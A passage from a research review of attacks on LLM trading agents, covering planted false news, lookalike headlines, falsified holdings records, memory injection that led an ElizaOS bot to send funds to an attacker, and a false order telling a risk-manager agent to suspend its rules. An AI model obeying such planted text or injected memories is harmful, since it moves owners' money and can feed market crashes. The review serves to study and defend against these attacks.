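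Success also varied between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a separate set of 990 runs on 22 kinds of invented event, false regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions on average, while vague talk about a stock's reputation changed 26%. Of the 543 changed decisions, 474 fully matched the direction the text implied. In another 60, false bad news led the agent to cancel a planned purchase, when a full match would have required a sale.

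### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena changed one feature of the wording at a time in five false reports and tested each version five times on a single stock. The clearest result came from a false report that a chief executive had been arrested, which changed the decision every time in its original form but never without its official source or its urgent wording. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60–80%, and length made little difference.

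They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility rather than to evidence. This is probably partly right, but some of the phrases they removed also carried information. For example, a statement that the exchange has halted trading in a stock is a further fact about the company's situation, so an agent could sensibly react less to a report without it. The test is also small, with one stock per report and only one model, GPT-4o-mini.

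Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted invented articles in a collection of 17.4 million real ones and asked small open models to forecast the probability of various events. A single invented article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts to the other side of 50%. In another test, with five articles per question, they attributed the same articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or outlets common in the collection. The average forecast moved by about 21 percentage points with each label.

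The two findings may be compatible. Lu and Zhang swapped one publisher's name for another, whereas Wang and Saxena removed attribution from the text. Trading decisions also have thresholds, so if a slightly weaker story leaves the agent just short of selling, the measured success rate drops from 100% to zero, while a probability forecast would have moved by only a point or two. At most, the trading result shows that the wording of a report matters, not that agents can tell a reputable publisher from an obscure one.

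Even if agents respond to these signs, removing them from the feed would be a poor defence. Genuine breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent, so an agent whose feed lacked those features would miss real events.

### The trade the agent already intended

With unaltered news, the agent would have chosen to hold ten of the 15 stocks and buy the other five. Information injection changed 68% of the decisions to hold and 48% of the decisions to buy. Each stock had only one intended trade on the test date, so some of this difference may come from the stocks themselves rather than the type of decision. Microsoft, the least affected stock, was among the ten holds.

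The gap was far wider for some kinds of text. False technical indicators changed 91% of the decisions to hold but only 12% of the decisions to buy. These texts imitated the signs of a coming rise, so they gave an agent that was already about to buy little reason to change its decision. False facts changed 69% of the decisions to hold and 100% of the decisions to buy. Two of these false facts, both about misconduct by company executives, changed the decision on every stock in every run.

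Invented good news generally scored higher than invented bad news for the same reason. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. An agent with no shares can respond to good news by buying, but it may continue to hold after bad news, which counts as a failed attack.

In a test of eight false texts on five stocks, the success rate was 58% when the agent's account was empty and zero when it held shares, whether at a profit or a loss. The agent had already decided to sell those shares before it saw any false news, so a false story urging it to sell could not count as a success. Wang and Saxena therefore don't treat the zero as evidence of robustness.

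Testing an agent only on days when it plans to do nothing, or only on days when it plans to buy, therefore gives misleading results.

### Why a changed decision need not lose money

The effect of a changed decision on an account depends on what the price does next. Leaving out trading costs:

change in account value = (shares held after the attack − shares it would have held) × change in price

Suppose false good news leads an agent to buy 160 shares at $100 when it would otherwise have stayed in cash. The account gains $480 if the price rises to $103 and loses $480 if it falls to $97, but the attack succeeded equally well in both cases.

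Wang and Saxena measured this with a backtest of six stocks over two months. Each account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The agent read false good news every day in one set of runs and false bad news every day in another. The table shows how the accounts differed from the same accounts without an attack. A positive drawdown figure means the worst fall from a peak was deeper under attack.

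| Stock | Good news: final value | Good news: maximum drawdown | Bad news: final value | Bad news: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
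| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
| Average | +$1,309 | +7.9 points | −$309 | −4.1 points |

False good news increased the value of five of the six accounts. Much of the average gain came from Micron, and the average would be $590 without it. Each of these accounts also had a deeper temporary fall, because the agent held more stock than its own policy called for. False bad news kept the agent out of the market, which reduced risk but cost money on three of the stocks. In a falling market, these gains and losses would probably have been reversed.

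The Bitcoin study shows the same disconnect between an attack's success and its effect on returns. The most successful attack changed 16 decisions but lowered the agent's return only from 23.50% to 22.27%. The three comparison attacks raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%, so an owner who looked only at the account balance would have seen strong results.

A single false news item had little effect in Wang and Saxena's backtest. On average, it added $30 to the account if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. In the study of altered headlines, one day of alterations lowered the return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or $367 on a $10,000 account. That test lasted seven times as long, and its ten stocks shared one pool of cash, so an early change had more time and more trades in which to affect the result.

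The attacks can still do harm. An owner who chose a cautious strategy doesn't want someone else to decide how much stock the account holds, even if the result is profitable. In the two-month backtest, each false good-news story led the agent to commit between $16,000 and $17,000, most of what it could spend. Many agents could also be reading the same story.

### Cautious settings, busier feeds and price history

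Wang and Saxena ran their agent with three trading styles. On average, false news changed 70% of decisions in the aggressive style, 55% in the medium style and 28% in the conservative style, where the agent is instructed to trade only when the trend is very clear.

In the conservative style, the average combines a rate of zero for the three stocks the agent intended to hold with 70% for the two it intended to buy. For Tesla, one of those two, the conservative style did worse than the aggressive one, at 70% against 50%. The cautious instructions seem to make the agent require stronger evidence to start a trade, but not to abandon one. That still helps an owner who mainly worries about unwanted purchases. The study didn't measure how many good trades the cautious agent missed on genuine news.

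Wang and Saxena also tested whether a single false story has less influence in a crowded feed. They added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the news for three stocks. The false story changed the decision in all 60 runs, including those with 240 other headlines. But the extra headlines were synthetic and concerned the market in general. None was about the company in the story, and none contradicted it, so the test shows only that volume alone doesn't help. An accurate report from the same company on the same day might have reduced the false story's influence.

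Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices, including volatility and falls from earlier highs, and told it what had followed similar periods in the past. This was meant to help the agent notice when a story didn't fit the market. The success rate dropped from 26.67% to 18.33%, or from 16 days to 11.

It's less clear that the agent became more sceptical. With the price summary, false items made up 42% of the news it retrieved, down from 69%. Changed decisions fell by slightly less than the share of false news did, so the agent may have changed fewer decisions because it read less false news. The attacked agent also earned more with the summary (32.26%) than without it. But no run combined the summary with unaltered news, so it is unknown how much of that return came from resisting the attack and how much from trading on better information.

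### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena ran most of their trials on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it is quick and cheap enough for an individual to run all day. They repeated five of their strongest attacks on two other OpenAI models, the larger GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5, using five stocks and three runs of each combination. Two of the five attacks used false facts, so that type of attack counts twice in the averages below.

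| Model | False facts | Market mood | False indicators | Simulated agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o resisted the false indicators and the simulated agreement completely, but still acted on nearly all the false facts. GPT-5 resisted the false facts better and the other two attacks less well. It never acted on the false facts for two stocks where it had no position, but they changed about 72% of its decisions on the other three. These figures are rough because they come from only 25 combinations of attack and stock. GPT-5's temperature is fixed, so its baseline was the majority decision of three runs, and some of the changes may be normal variation. OpenAI has since released newer models, and these results can't show how those would trade.

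A further test compared models from three companies on 12 strong attacks, first with the adversarial label and then with the false item placed at the top of the feed like any other headline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but changed its decision in 46% of runs without the label. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed their decisions in about 70% of runs with or without the label. The item's position changed along with the label, so either could have caused the difference. Labelling the attacks in a test may make some models look much safer than they are.

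The choice of model mattered more for altered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues replaced FinBERT with nine other models, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most robust. It recognised the company in 88% of headlines with lookalike letters, and its average loss was half a point. GPT-5 recognised the company in 50% of them, and its return changed by an average of two points.

On unaltered news, however, the system earned less with the more robust model, returning 16.8% with o3 and 19.2% with FinBERT. On these figures, o3 would be the better choice only if the owner expected at least a three-in-four chance of one lookalike attack during the 14 months. A gap of 2.4 percentage points in a single backtest could easily be luck, so the calculation mainly illustrates the trade-off.

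The closest test on newer models asked for forecasts instead of trades. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave models 183 questions about stock movements in 2026, along with five passages of news. They then put one invented article at the top and counted how often a forecast that had opposed the article switched to its side:

| Model | Opposing stock forecasts reversed |
|---|---|
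| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% |

Their controls tested whether the false claim itself changed decisions or whether any added document would, which the trading study had left open. When they put a genuine article in the same position, 22% of decisions (up, down or too small to act on) changed, compared with 64% for an invented one. Most of the effect therefore came from the false claim. Repeating the forecast with nothing added reversed 17% of the opposing forecasts, since many were already close to zero.

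These rates, like Wang and Saxena's, apply once the model has the article. When Zhang and Stadie placed the article in a news archive, systems that used a single standard retrieval method found it in 2% to 15% of runs. Two designs based on leading forecasting services, which make many searches for each question, found it in about 90%. An agent that searches more thoroughly is therefore more likely to find the false story.

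The forecasts followed the same pattern as the trading accounts. Average accuracy barely changed under attack, because the gains when the attacker guessed the direction correctly roughly offset the losses when the attacker guessed wrong. These results cover only forecasts, and a model that predicts a fall won't necessarily sell.

### Contradictions and unsupported claims

GPT-4o's results suggest that a model can check news against the data in its prompt without any knowledge of the outside world. The prompt contains the stock's real indicators, so if a false item gives different values, the model can see that one set must be wrong. Agents are also fairly good at noticing when a story is about another company. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent false news that named a different stock from the one it was trading, only 7% of its decisions changed, mostly when the two companies were in related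 businesses.

A report that an executive was arrested last night is different, because nothing in the prompt conflicts with it. Prices up to yesterday's close would look the same whether or not the arrest happened, and the model's training data ended before the event. With more reasoning, the agent can show that the claim is plausible and work out what it would mean for the share price, but it needs information from another source to establish that the arrest took place. Agents may also miss contradictions that are in the prompt, since GPT-5 acted on false indicators in 60% of runs.

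Zhang and Stadie showed four of the newer models one passage at a time, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. In a feed of 100 items of which five were false, a filter with those rates would remove all or nearly all of the false items and about 43 of the 95 real ones. Genuine news about recent events is as absent from a model's training data as invented news, so both are unfamiliar to it.

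The models rarely raised such doubts while forecasting. When a system forecast from a single search, the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the attacked forecasts, and only 6% of the explanations questioned whether the event had happened.

The models did much better at a different task, picking out the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was false. The invented articles must therefore have differed from the genuine ones in some way that a model can detect, which counts against Wang and Saxena's view that content alone can't separate them. A language model wrote all the invented articles, so the difference may come from how they were produced, and a human forger might not leave the same traces. An agent reading a live feed also lacks the hint that made this task easy, since it doesn't know how many items are false, and on most days there may be none.

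## Experiments with tampered agents and cooperating agents

An attacker with access to the agent itself can change what it takes as given, such as its instructions, its memory or the number of shares it owns. Yan and colleagues made such changes one at a time and measured how each affected a month of trading. Other studies have tested whether an error in one agent changes the trade made by its team.

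### Changed news, prices and instructions

*TradeTrap* uses the October backtest described earlier, with an adaptive agent that picks its own tools and a procedural agent that follows fixed steps. The table gives the return for the month.

| Change | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, disturbed | Procedural, clean | Procedural, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59% | 5.26% | No run with real news | 5.83% |
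| Rewritten instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| False trades in the stored history | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The adaptive agent's clean return is higher in the first row because that run included real news. Invented crises and breakthroughs cut the return by more than half but did not concentrate the agent's bets further. Its largest holding averaged 26% of the account without news, 43% with real news and 41% with false news, so the bigger bets came from having a news feed, whether real or false.

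Yan and colleagues conclude that fixed steps partly protected the procedural agent from false news, because its return stayed close to the clean baseline, but that baseline appears to be the adaptive agent's. The procedural agent's own clean returns were below 1%, and it was never run with real news, so the experiment can't show whether the false news helped or hurt it.

Rewriting the instructions to reverse their directional cues had a much clearer effect on the adaptive agent. It made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost the whole account in a single stock. The backtest leaves out trading costs, which would have made the result worse. The procedural agent lost only a third of a percentage point. That difference may mean little, because the paper gives one figure per condition with no range across repeated runs, and the procedural agent's two clean runs differed in volatility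 (9.3% and 5.7%).

In another test, a hostile tool server replaced the real prices. On the first day it reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100, and the agent spent $1,900 on what looked like bargains. The next day the server reported prices of about $521 for Microsoft and $258 for Apple, and the agent sold everything to lock in a gain of about $3,000 that existed only in the false data. On the third day the agent made no trades and acted as though it still owned nine Apple shares.

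The model may have read a faulty record correctly on the third day, although Yan and colleagues describe that day as a hallucination. In the log, the notes on that day's input mention that part of the holding remained, and the reported cash balance had dropped by roughly the price of nine Apple shares.

*TradeTrap* names trade execution as the fourth component that attackers can target, through delays and misuse of the order tool, but reports no experiment on it.

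In *TRADERBENCH*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated crypto trading under four progressive forms of market manipulation. Seven of the models scored about 33 and varied by less than one point across the conditions. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models followed fixed strategies and did not adapt to the market, rather than as robustness. An agent that pays little attention to prices is hard to mislead with false ones, but it will also miss real changes. Letting the models reason for longer raised their information retrieval scores by 26 points but their crypto trading scores by only 0.3.

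### How false holdings led to a 61% loss

The largest loss in *TradeTrap* occurred when the researchers altered the interface that reports the procedural agent's holdings so that it always showed the same positive number of shares. They left prices, news and instructions unaltered, and a separate file kept the correct record of every trade.

Suppose an agent owns 10 shares worth $100 each and decides to sell them when rebalancing. The sale goes through, but the interface still shows 10 shares. The agent therefore sells 10 more, and because the simulation allows short selling, these are borrowed shares that it must buy back later. After six sales it owes 50 shares. Each sale adds $1,000 to its cash balance, so the account appears to be growing. If the price then rises to $110, buying back the 50 shares costs $500 more than the agent received for them.

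In the experiment, the market rose while the agent kept selling. Its positions averaged 647% of the account's value, compared with 21% in the clean run. At that ratio, a 10% rise in the stock would cost about 65% of the account. The $5,000 account ended the month at $1,928.82, a loss of 61.4% (the paper's results table gives 61.02%). At its worst, the account was 92% below an earlier peak.

A real broker would probably have stopped this sooner. Brokers require collateral for borrowed shares and can close positions when the collateral runs short. Many retail accounts can't sell short at all, and in those the second sale would have failed. The 61% figure therefore reflects both a false record and a simulation that let the position grow to several times the value of the account.

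The adaptive agent received the opposite false information. Its interface always reported that it held no shares of one stock, so it kept buying more. The stock rose, and the agent's return increased from 7.81% to 9.83%, while its largest holding peaked at 63% of the account instead of 39%. The agent could spend only the cash it had, which limited the damage in a way that short selling did not.

Yan and colleagues conclude from these results that procedural agents cope better with bad news but are highly vulnerable to corrupted records. The evidence for that vulnerability is weaker than it appears, because the two agents received different false records. An adaptive agent that always saw a positive holding might also have kept selling until it had a large short position.

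### The objection about inside access

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues object that *TradeTrap* assumes the attacker has access to tool servers and to the interfaces that report an account's state. The objection can go further, since an attacker who controls them might be able to steal the broker credentials and place orders directly, without needing to deceive the model.

Some insiders have less access than others, though. A company that supplies a portfolio tool can control what the agent reads about its holdings without having permission to trade. Falsifying a record may also attract less attention than placing an unauthorised order, because the agent still places every order itself.

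A software fault could also make the interface return an old holding after every sale, and the agent would then behave as it did in the experiment. The 61% loss therefore matters even to an owner who trusts everyone with access to the system. But the figure doesn't show how likely such a fault is, or how many attackers could get the access needed to imitate one.

Two of the five attacks in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* need only the ability to publish online, while the other three involve tampering with an agent's prompt inside the system. The distinction between inside and outside access is not always clear, because outsiders can sometimes write to an agent's memory by talking to it.

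### False memories in crypto agents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They report that bots built with it manage more than $25 million in total. They describe everything the model sees at time *t* as a context with four parts:

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

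An agent works from the user's request, outside data, fixed background knowledge and the history of past interactions. Ordinary prompt injection alters the request or the outside data, while memory injection alters the history, which lets it affect requests that other people make days later.

The researchers first gave their own bot an account on the social network X and access to a crypto wallet. When somebody replied to the bot and asked for money, it sent 0.001 ether (Ethereum's currency), initially on a test network and then on the main network with real funds. Because the bot belonged to the researchers, no money was stolen. Marking outside text as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped the attack.

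Memory injection got past that defence. On the chat service Discord, an attacker sent the bot a message containing an invented record of past activity and ending with a harmless question. The bot answered only the question but stored the whole message in a history shared across platforms and users. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the bot sent the money to the attacker's address on the test network. The attacker only had to message the bot and did not need access to the database.

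ElizaOS keeps the wallet's private keys where the model can't read them. That protects the keys from leaking, but the model still decides when to use the wallet and where to send the money.

To measure the problem more widely, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark that includes 135 multi-step crypto tasks and 564 attacks on them. They put the same core malicious instructions either in outside data or in the agent's retrieved memory and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better. Instructions in outside data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories still succeeded 55% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model. Telling models to be cautious, or to ask the user for confirmation before any transaction, also helped much less against false memories than against instructions in outside data.

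The benchmark inserted the false memory directly into the model's context. Its success rates therefore apply only when the attacker has already added the entry to the memory store and the agent's software has retrieved it. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

Further training protected against memory attacks far better than warnings in the prompt did. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on examples that included these attacks. The attack success rate on simple one-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed 87% of tasks when there was no attack. Prompt-based defences stopped only about 30% of the attacks. Since the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, the result doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds.

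A crypto transfer is also easier to exploit than a stock order because it sends money straight to the attacker and nobody can reverse it. An agent that can only trade within a brokerage account can't pay a stranger, so a false memory would have to cause a bad trade, and the attacker would need a way to profit from that trade.

### Reported losses from deployed agents

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* cites two six-figure losses by agents that controlled real wallets. In March 2025, a crypto bot called AIXBT sent 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, to an attacker. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker allegedly used fraudulent prompts through the bot's dashboard. The Block, a crypto news site, reported in its headline that a hacker gained unauthorised access to that dashboard. If these accounts are right, the attacker got inside the operator's system, as *TradeTrap* assumes, rather than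 fooling the bot with a public post.

The second loss, in 2026, involved an OpenAI employee's agent. It "accidentally" sent $442,000 to a beggar, according to a headline from the news site Cointelegraph. Somebody had presumably asked for money, but Na and colleagues describe the event as an unguarded action, not an attack.

These accounts show that people have given agents enough authority to lose six-figure sums in a single transfer. Neither loss came from a stock trade, and the accounts do not confirm a case in which an outsider used planted text alone to make a deployed agent move funds.

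### From an analyst's report to the final decision

Teams of agents add steps between the text an attacker plants and the order that reaches the market. Na and colleagues based their main test on the *TradingAgents* design. In this design, analyst agents read news, social media, company accounts and prices, and write reports. Two researcher agents debate the reports, one arguing for the investment and the other against it. A trader agent turns the debate into a proposal, and a risk manager agent makes the final decision.

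Suppose one of the ten news articles given to the news analyst is false. The analyst's report may repeat the claim without naming its source. The optimistic researcher can then build an argument on it, and the trader receives a reasoned case for buying. By then no agent is looking at the original article, and several agents seem to support the claim. The extra steps can also reduce the error's effect if the other analysts disagree or the risk manager rejects the proposal.

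The test covered Bitcoin and four large US technology stocks on 61 trading days from January to March 2026. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted:

success rate = days changed to the target ÷ days whose clean decision was not the target

| Role | Attack | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | 10% of articles replaced with false ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
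| Social media analyst | Instructions added to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Told to argue for the target whatever the evidence | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Told to do the opposite of what the analysis suggests | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A false order from above to suspend risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The attacks on the risk manager succeeded nearly every time because it made the final decision, regardless of what the analysts and researchers concluded. The attacks also used an unusually forceful message, so the success rate doesn't show that a risk manager is easier to fool than a trader. The results do show the danger of having one agent both perform the safety check and make the final decision. Attackers had far less influence through the news. Even when 80% of the articles were false, the success rate for buying reached only 30.6%.

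Na and colleagues suggest that the rates in that row may be low because an intact risk manager rejected many of the hijacked trader's proposals. They did not test this separately.

The share of decisions changed was again a poor guide to losses. Across both directions, the attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the median effect of a successful change on a $100,000 account was zero. One reason is that the simulated account could not sell short, so changing "hold" to "sell" had no effect when it held no shares. The average loss per attempt was $43, compared with $60 for the persuasive researcher, which changed about half as many decisions.

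*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a related ICLR 2026 paper, uses the same four roles and five attacks on six large technology stocks, and also combines attacks. Its abstract reports critical vulnerabilities in every role but gives no success rates. The two papers are too similar in design to count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Poisoned posts about one stock

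*Contagion on the Trading Floor*, by Sua, Dong and colleagues, tracks the error within the team as well as in its trades. Three analysts covered social media, news and company fundamentals for Apple shares in November 2021. A coordinator combined their reports, and other components checked risk and placed orders. The attacker controlled between 15% and 75% of the social media posts that the team read.

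The researchers measured how far each agent's forecast moved, on average, from its forecast without the attack:

belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − clean forecast)

When all the false posts were negative, the social media analyst's forecast shifted by −0.78 at the lowest dose and −1.41 at the highest. Only about half of this shift reached the coordinator's decision at each dose, because the other two analysts had read unaltered evidence. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, and the team's return was slightly higher with them than without.

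The researchers then changed the arrangement and kept the negative posts. The ranges below cover all five doses.

| Arrangement | Shift in the final forecast | Change in the month's return |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 points |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators that confer | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 points |
| One coordinator looks for good news and one for bad | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 points |
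| Three coordinators with overlapping evidence | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 points |

Every team did better than the single agent. The coordinators assigned to good and bad news produced almost the same forecast shift as one ordinary coordinator but lost much less money, so a smaller forecast error can't fully explain the difference in losses. Part of the difference could come from how a forecast turns into a position, since a slightly negative forecast and a slightly positive one can lead to different trades. Some could also be luck, because the test covers one stock in one month.

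Sua and colleagues argue that testing more stocks or months would mainly reduce the uncertainty, not change how the error spreads. That may hold for the forecasts, but it doesn't hold for the returns because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, negative posts could agree with the facts in a long falling market, where an agent that believed them might save money. When they repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the last two arrangements again lost little. The single agent again did worst on average, but the team with one coordinator lost more at the two highest doses.

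### Chains, separate analysts and debate

Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements of agents on eight stocks. They used one false text of each of their five kinds and ran each combination five times. In the first arrangement, a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader. In the second, three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which sent the trader a summary. In the third, a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, and the trader read the full record. The table shows how often the final action changed.

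| False text | Single agent | Chain | Separate analysts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Claims about market mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Simulated agreement among sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **All** | **75%** | **28.5%** | **9%** | **74.5%** |

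In all three arrangements, the false story appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run, including those in which the trader ignored it. With separate analysts, the aggregator weighed the story against the other evidence in a cautious summary, and the trader usually saw too little reason to change its decision. In the debate, the agents seemed to reach a consensus around the story. One-sided evidence was even more effective against the debating team than against a single agent.

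The debate also differed from the other arrangements in that its trader read everything the analysts had written, while the other traders read a summary. This might explain part of the result. A debate that ended in a cautious summary might have done better, and separate analysts might have done worse if their trader had read all their reports.

Wang and Saxena also checked whether the protected teams were simply reluctant to trade. The figures above compare each team's decisions under attack with the single agent's clean decisions. When each team was compared with its own clean decisions instead, the rates were 31% for the chain, 9.5% for separate analysts and 83.5% for debate. The ranking is the same, but debate looks worse than in the first comparison.

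### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and Saxena found that one arrangement cut the success rate from 75% to 9%, while Na and colleagues concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust. Na and colleagues tested four arrangements of three analysts, who covered prices, social media and news. These are the success rates when 10% of the news articles were false, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-235B:

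| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others' | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent reads all reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The last row is the closest match to Wang and Saxena's separate analysts, although it has no aggregator between the analysts and the agent that decides. With GPT-4.1, its rates of 6% and 24% lie on either side of their 9%. The two studies' measurements are therefore closer than their conclusions. Wang and Saxena compare a team with a single agent under one type of attack, and their team clearly did better. The other study's claim that "no architecture is inherently robust" covers every model, direction and attack it tested, so one bad cell in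 the table is enough to support it.

Both studies also found that most teams resisted attacks better than a single agent. When the attacker wanted the team to buy, the attack success rate averaged across three attacks was 70% for a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29% and 48% for the four teams. With Qwen3, it was 88% for the single agent and between 60% and 82% for the teams. The exception was debate in Wang and Saxena's test. The nearest equivalent in the other study, a team whose analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, was the most resistant team on average with GPT-4.1. With Qwen3, attacks on that team had the highest success rates in the table for both directions, so the effect of letting analysts influence each other seems to depend heavily on the model.

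The attacks differed in how many analysts they reached. Wang and Saxena placed one story in a feed that all three analysts read from different viewpoints. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, each attack corrupted one analyst, while the other two worked from other data. Some attacks also replaced an analyst's instructions, which a public post cannot do. With GPT-4.1 and an attacker who wanted to sell, hijacking the price analyst succeeded on 56% of days if one agent made the decision, but on only 0.3% under majority voting.

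Voting looks excellent on that evidence but poor in the "buy" column because of how the honest analysts vote. A corrupted vote to buy loses two to one if both honest analysts vote to hold, but it creates a majority if one of them already favours buying. With GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst voted to buy on 44.6% of the days that an attacker could change, which is close to the 44.2% success rate for false news. When the attacker corrupted the evidence of two analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

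The decisions agents make without an attack also affect what an attack's success rate measures. Under majority voting, GPT-4.1 chose to hold on 96% of days, so an attacker had a decision to change on nearly every day. Qwen3 usually chose to buy even without an attack, which left only 45 to 106 days, depending on the arrangement, on which an attacker could push it towards buying. The success rate also counts changes towards the target but ignores changes away from it. In two of the Qwen3 teams, hijacking the price analyst changed 40% and 52% of the available days to "buy", yet both teams bought less often overall than they did without the attack.

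A team that rarely trades can look both profitable and safe. With clean data, the voting team beat buying and holding each asset by 12.3 percentage points, the best result of the four. It chose to buy on only 11 of 305 occasions and to sell once, so much of its advantage probably came from staying in cash while prices fell. False news that pushed it to buy cut that advantage by 12 points. Because the team almost never voted to sell, one purchase prompted by false news could leave it holding the asset for the rest of the test.

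Wang and Saxena's result for separate analysts has a similar limitation. On unaltered news, the team of analysts made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. The test is too small to show whether the team, which ignored most invented events, would have acted on a real one.

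## Simulated markets with many agents

The experiments described so far follow one agent or one team in a market where its orders never move the price. That simplification is reasonable for somebody trading a few hundred Microsoft shares, but not if hundreds of agents hold the same stock and sell within minutes of each other, because each sale lowers the price that the next seller gets and the next agent reads.

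In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena recorded how three current models trade a single position. They then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents buy and sell with the measured probabilities. They wanted to estimate the damage such agents could do without safeguards such as automatic halts and hard limits.

### How three models trade one position

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini from here on). Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each. A snapshot showed recent share prices for Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and an account with 300 shares and a limit of 600. The five-minute price change ranged from −6% to +6%, and the account's shares were either newly bought or already down 3%. Half the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange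 Commission (SEC) was investigating the company over accounting irregularities.

When given the invented report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

Without the report, the models responded differently to price changes. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold after large falls if the account was already losing money (in 89% of cases after a 6% fall). Gemini often bought after a fall if the account had only just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if the account was already losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a crash by reacting to a headline but can't deepen one already under way, while DeepSeek can do both.

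Wang and Saxena gave Luna and DeepSeek two other invented headlines, a lowered company forecast and a chief executive's resignation. They also tried a prompt that imitates a multi-agent design, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urges caution. For every combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the multi-agent prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases. All of these headlines were bad news, so the test doesn't show how the models would react to a harmless one.

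The models' tendency to sell everything at once matters most for the market simulation, and the prompt may have encouraged it. The prompt asked for a single order, so the models had no direct way to sell gradually.

### Hoaxes from 2000 to 2023

The models also read four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest, a fake press release from 2000, cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. The others were the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Wang and Saxena kept each hoax's original source, but replaced "Emulex" with the name of the stock being traded and "Barack Obama" with "the President". The table shows how often each model sold.

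| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

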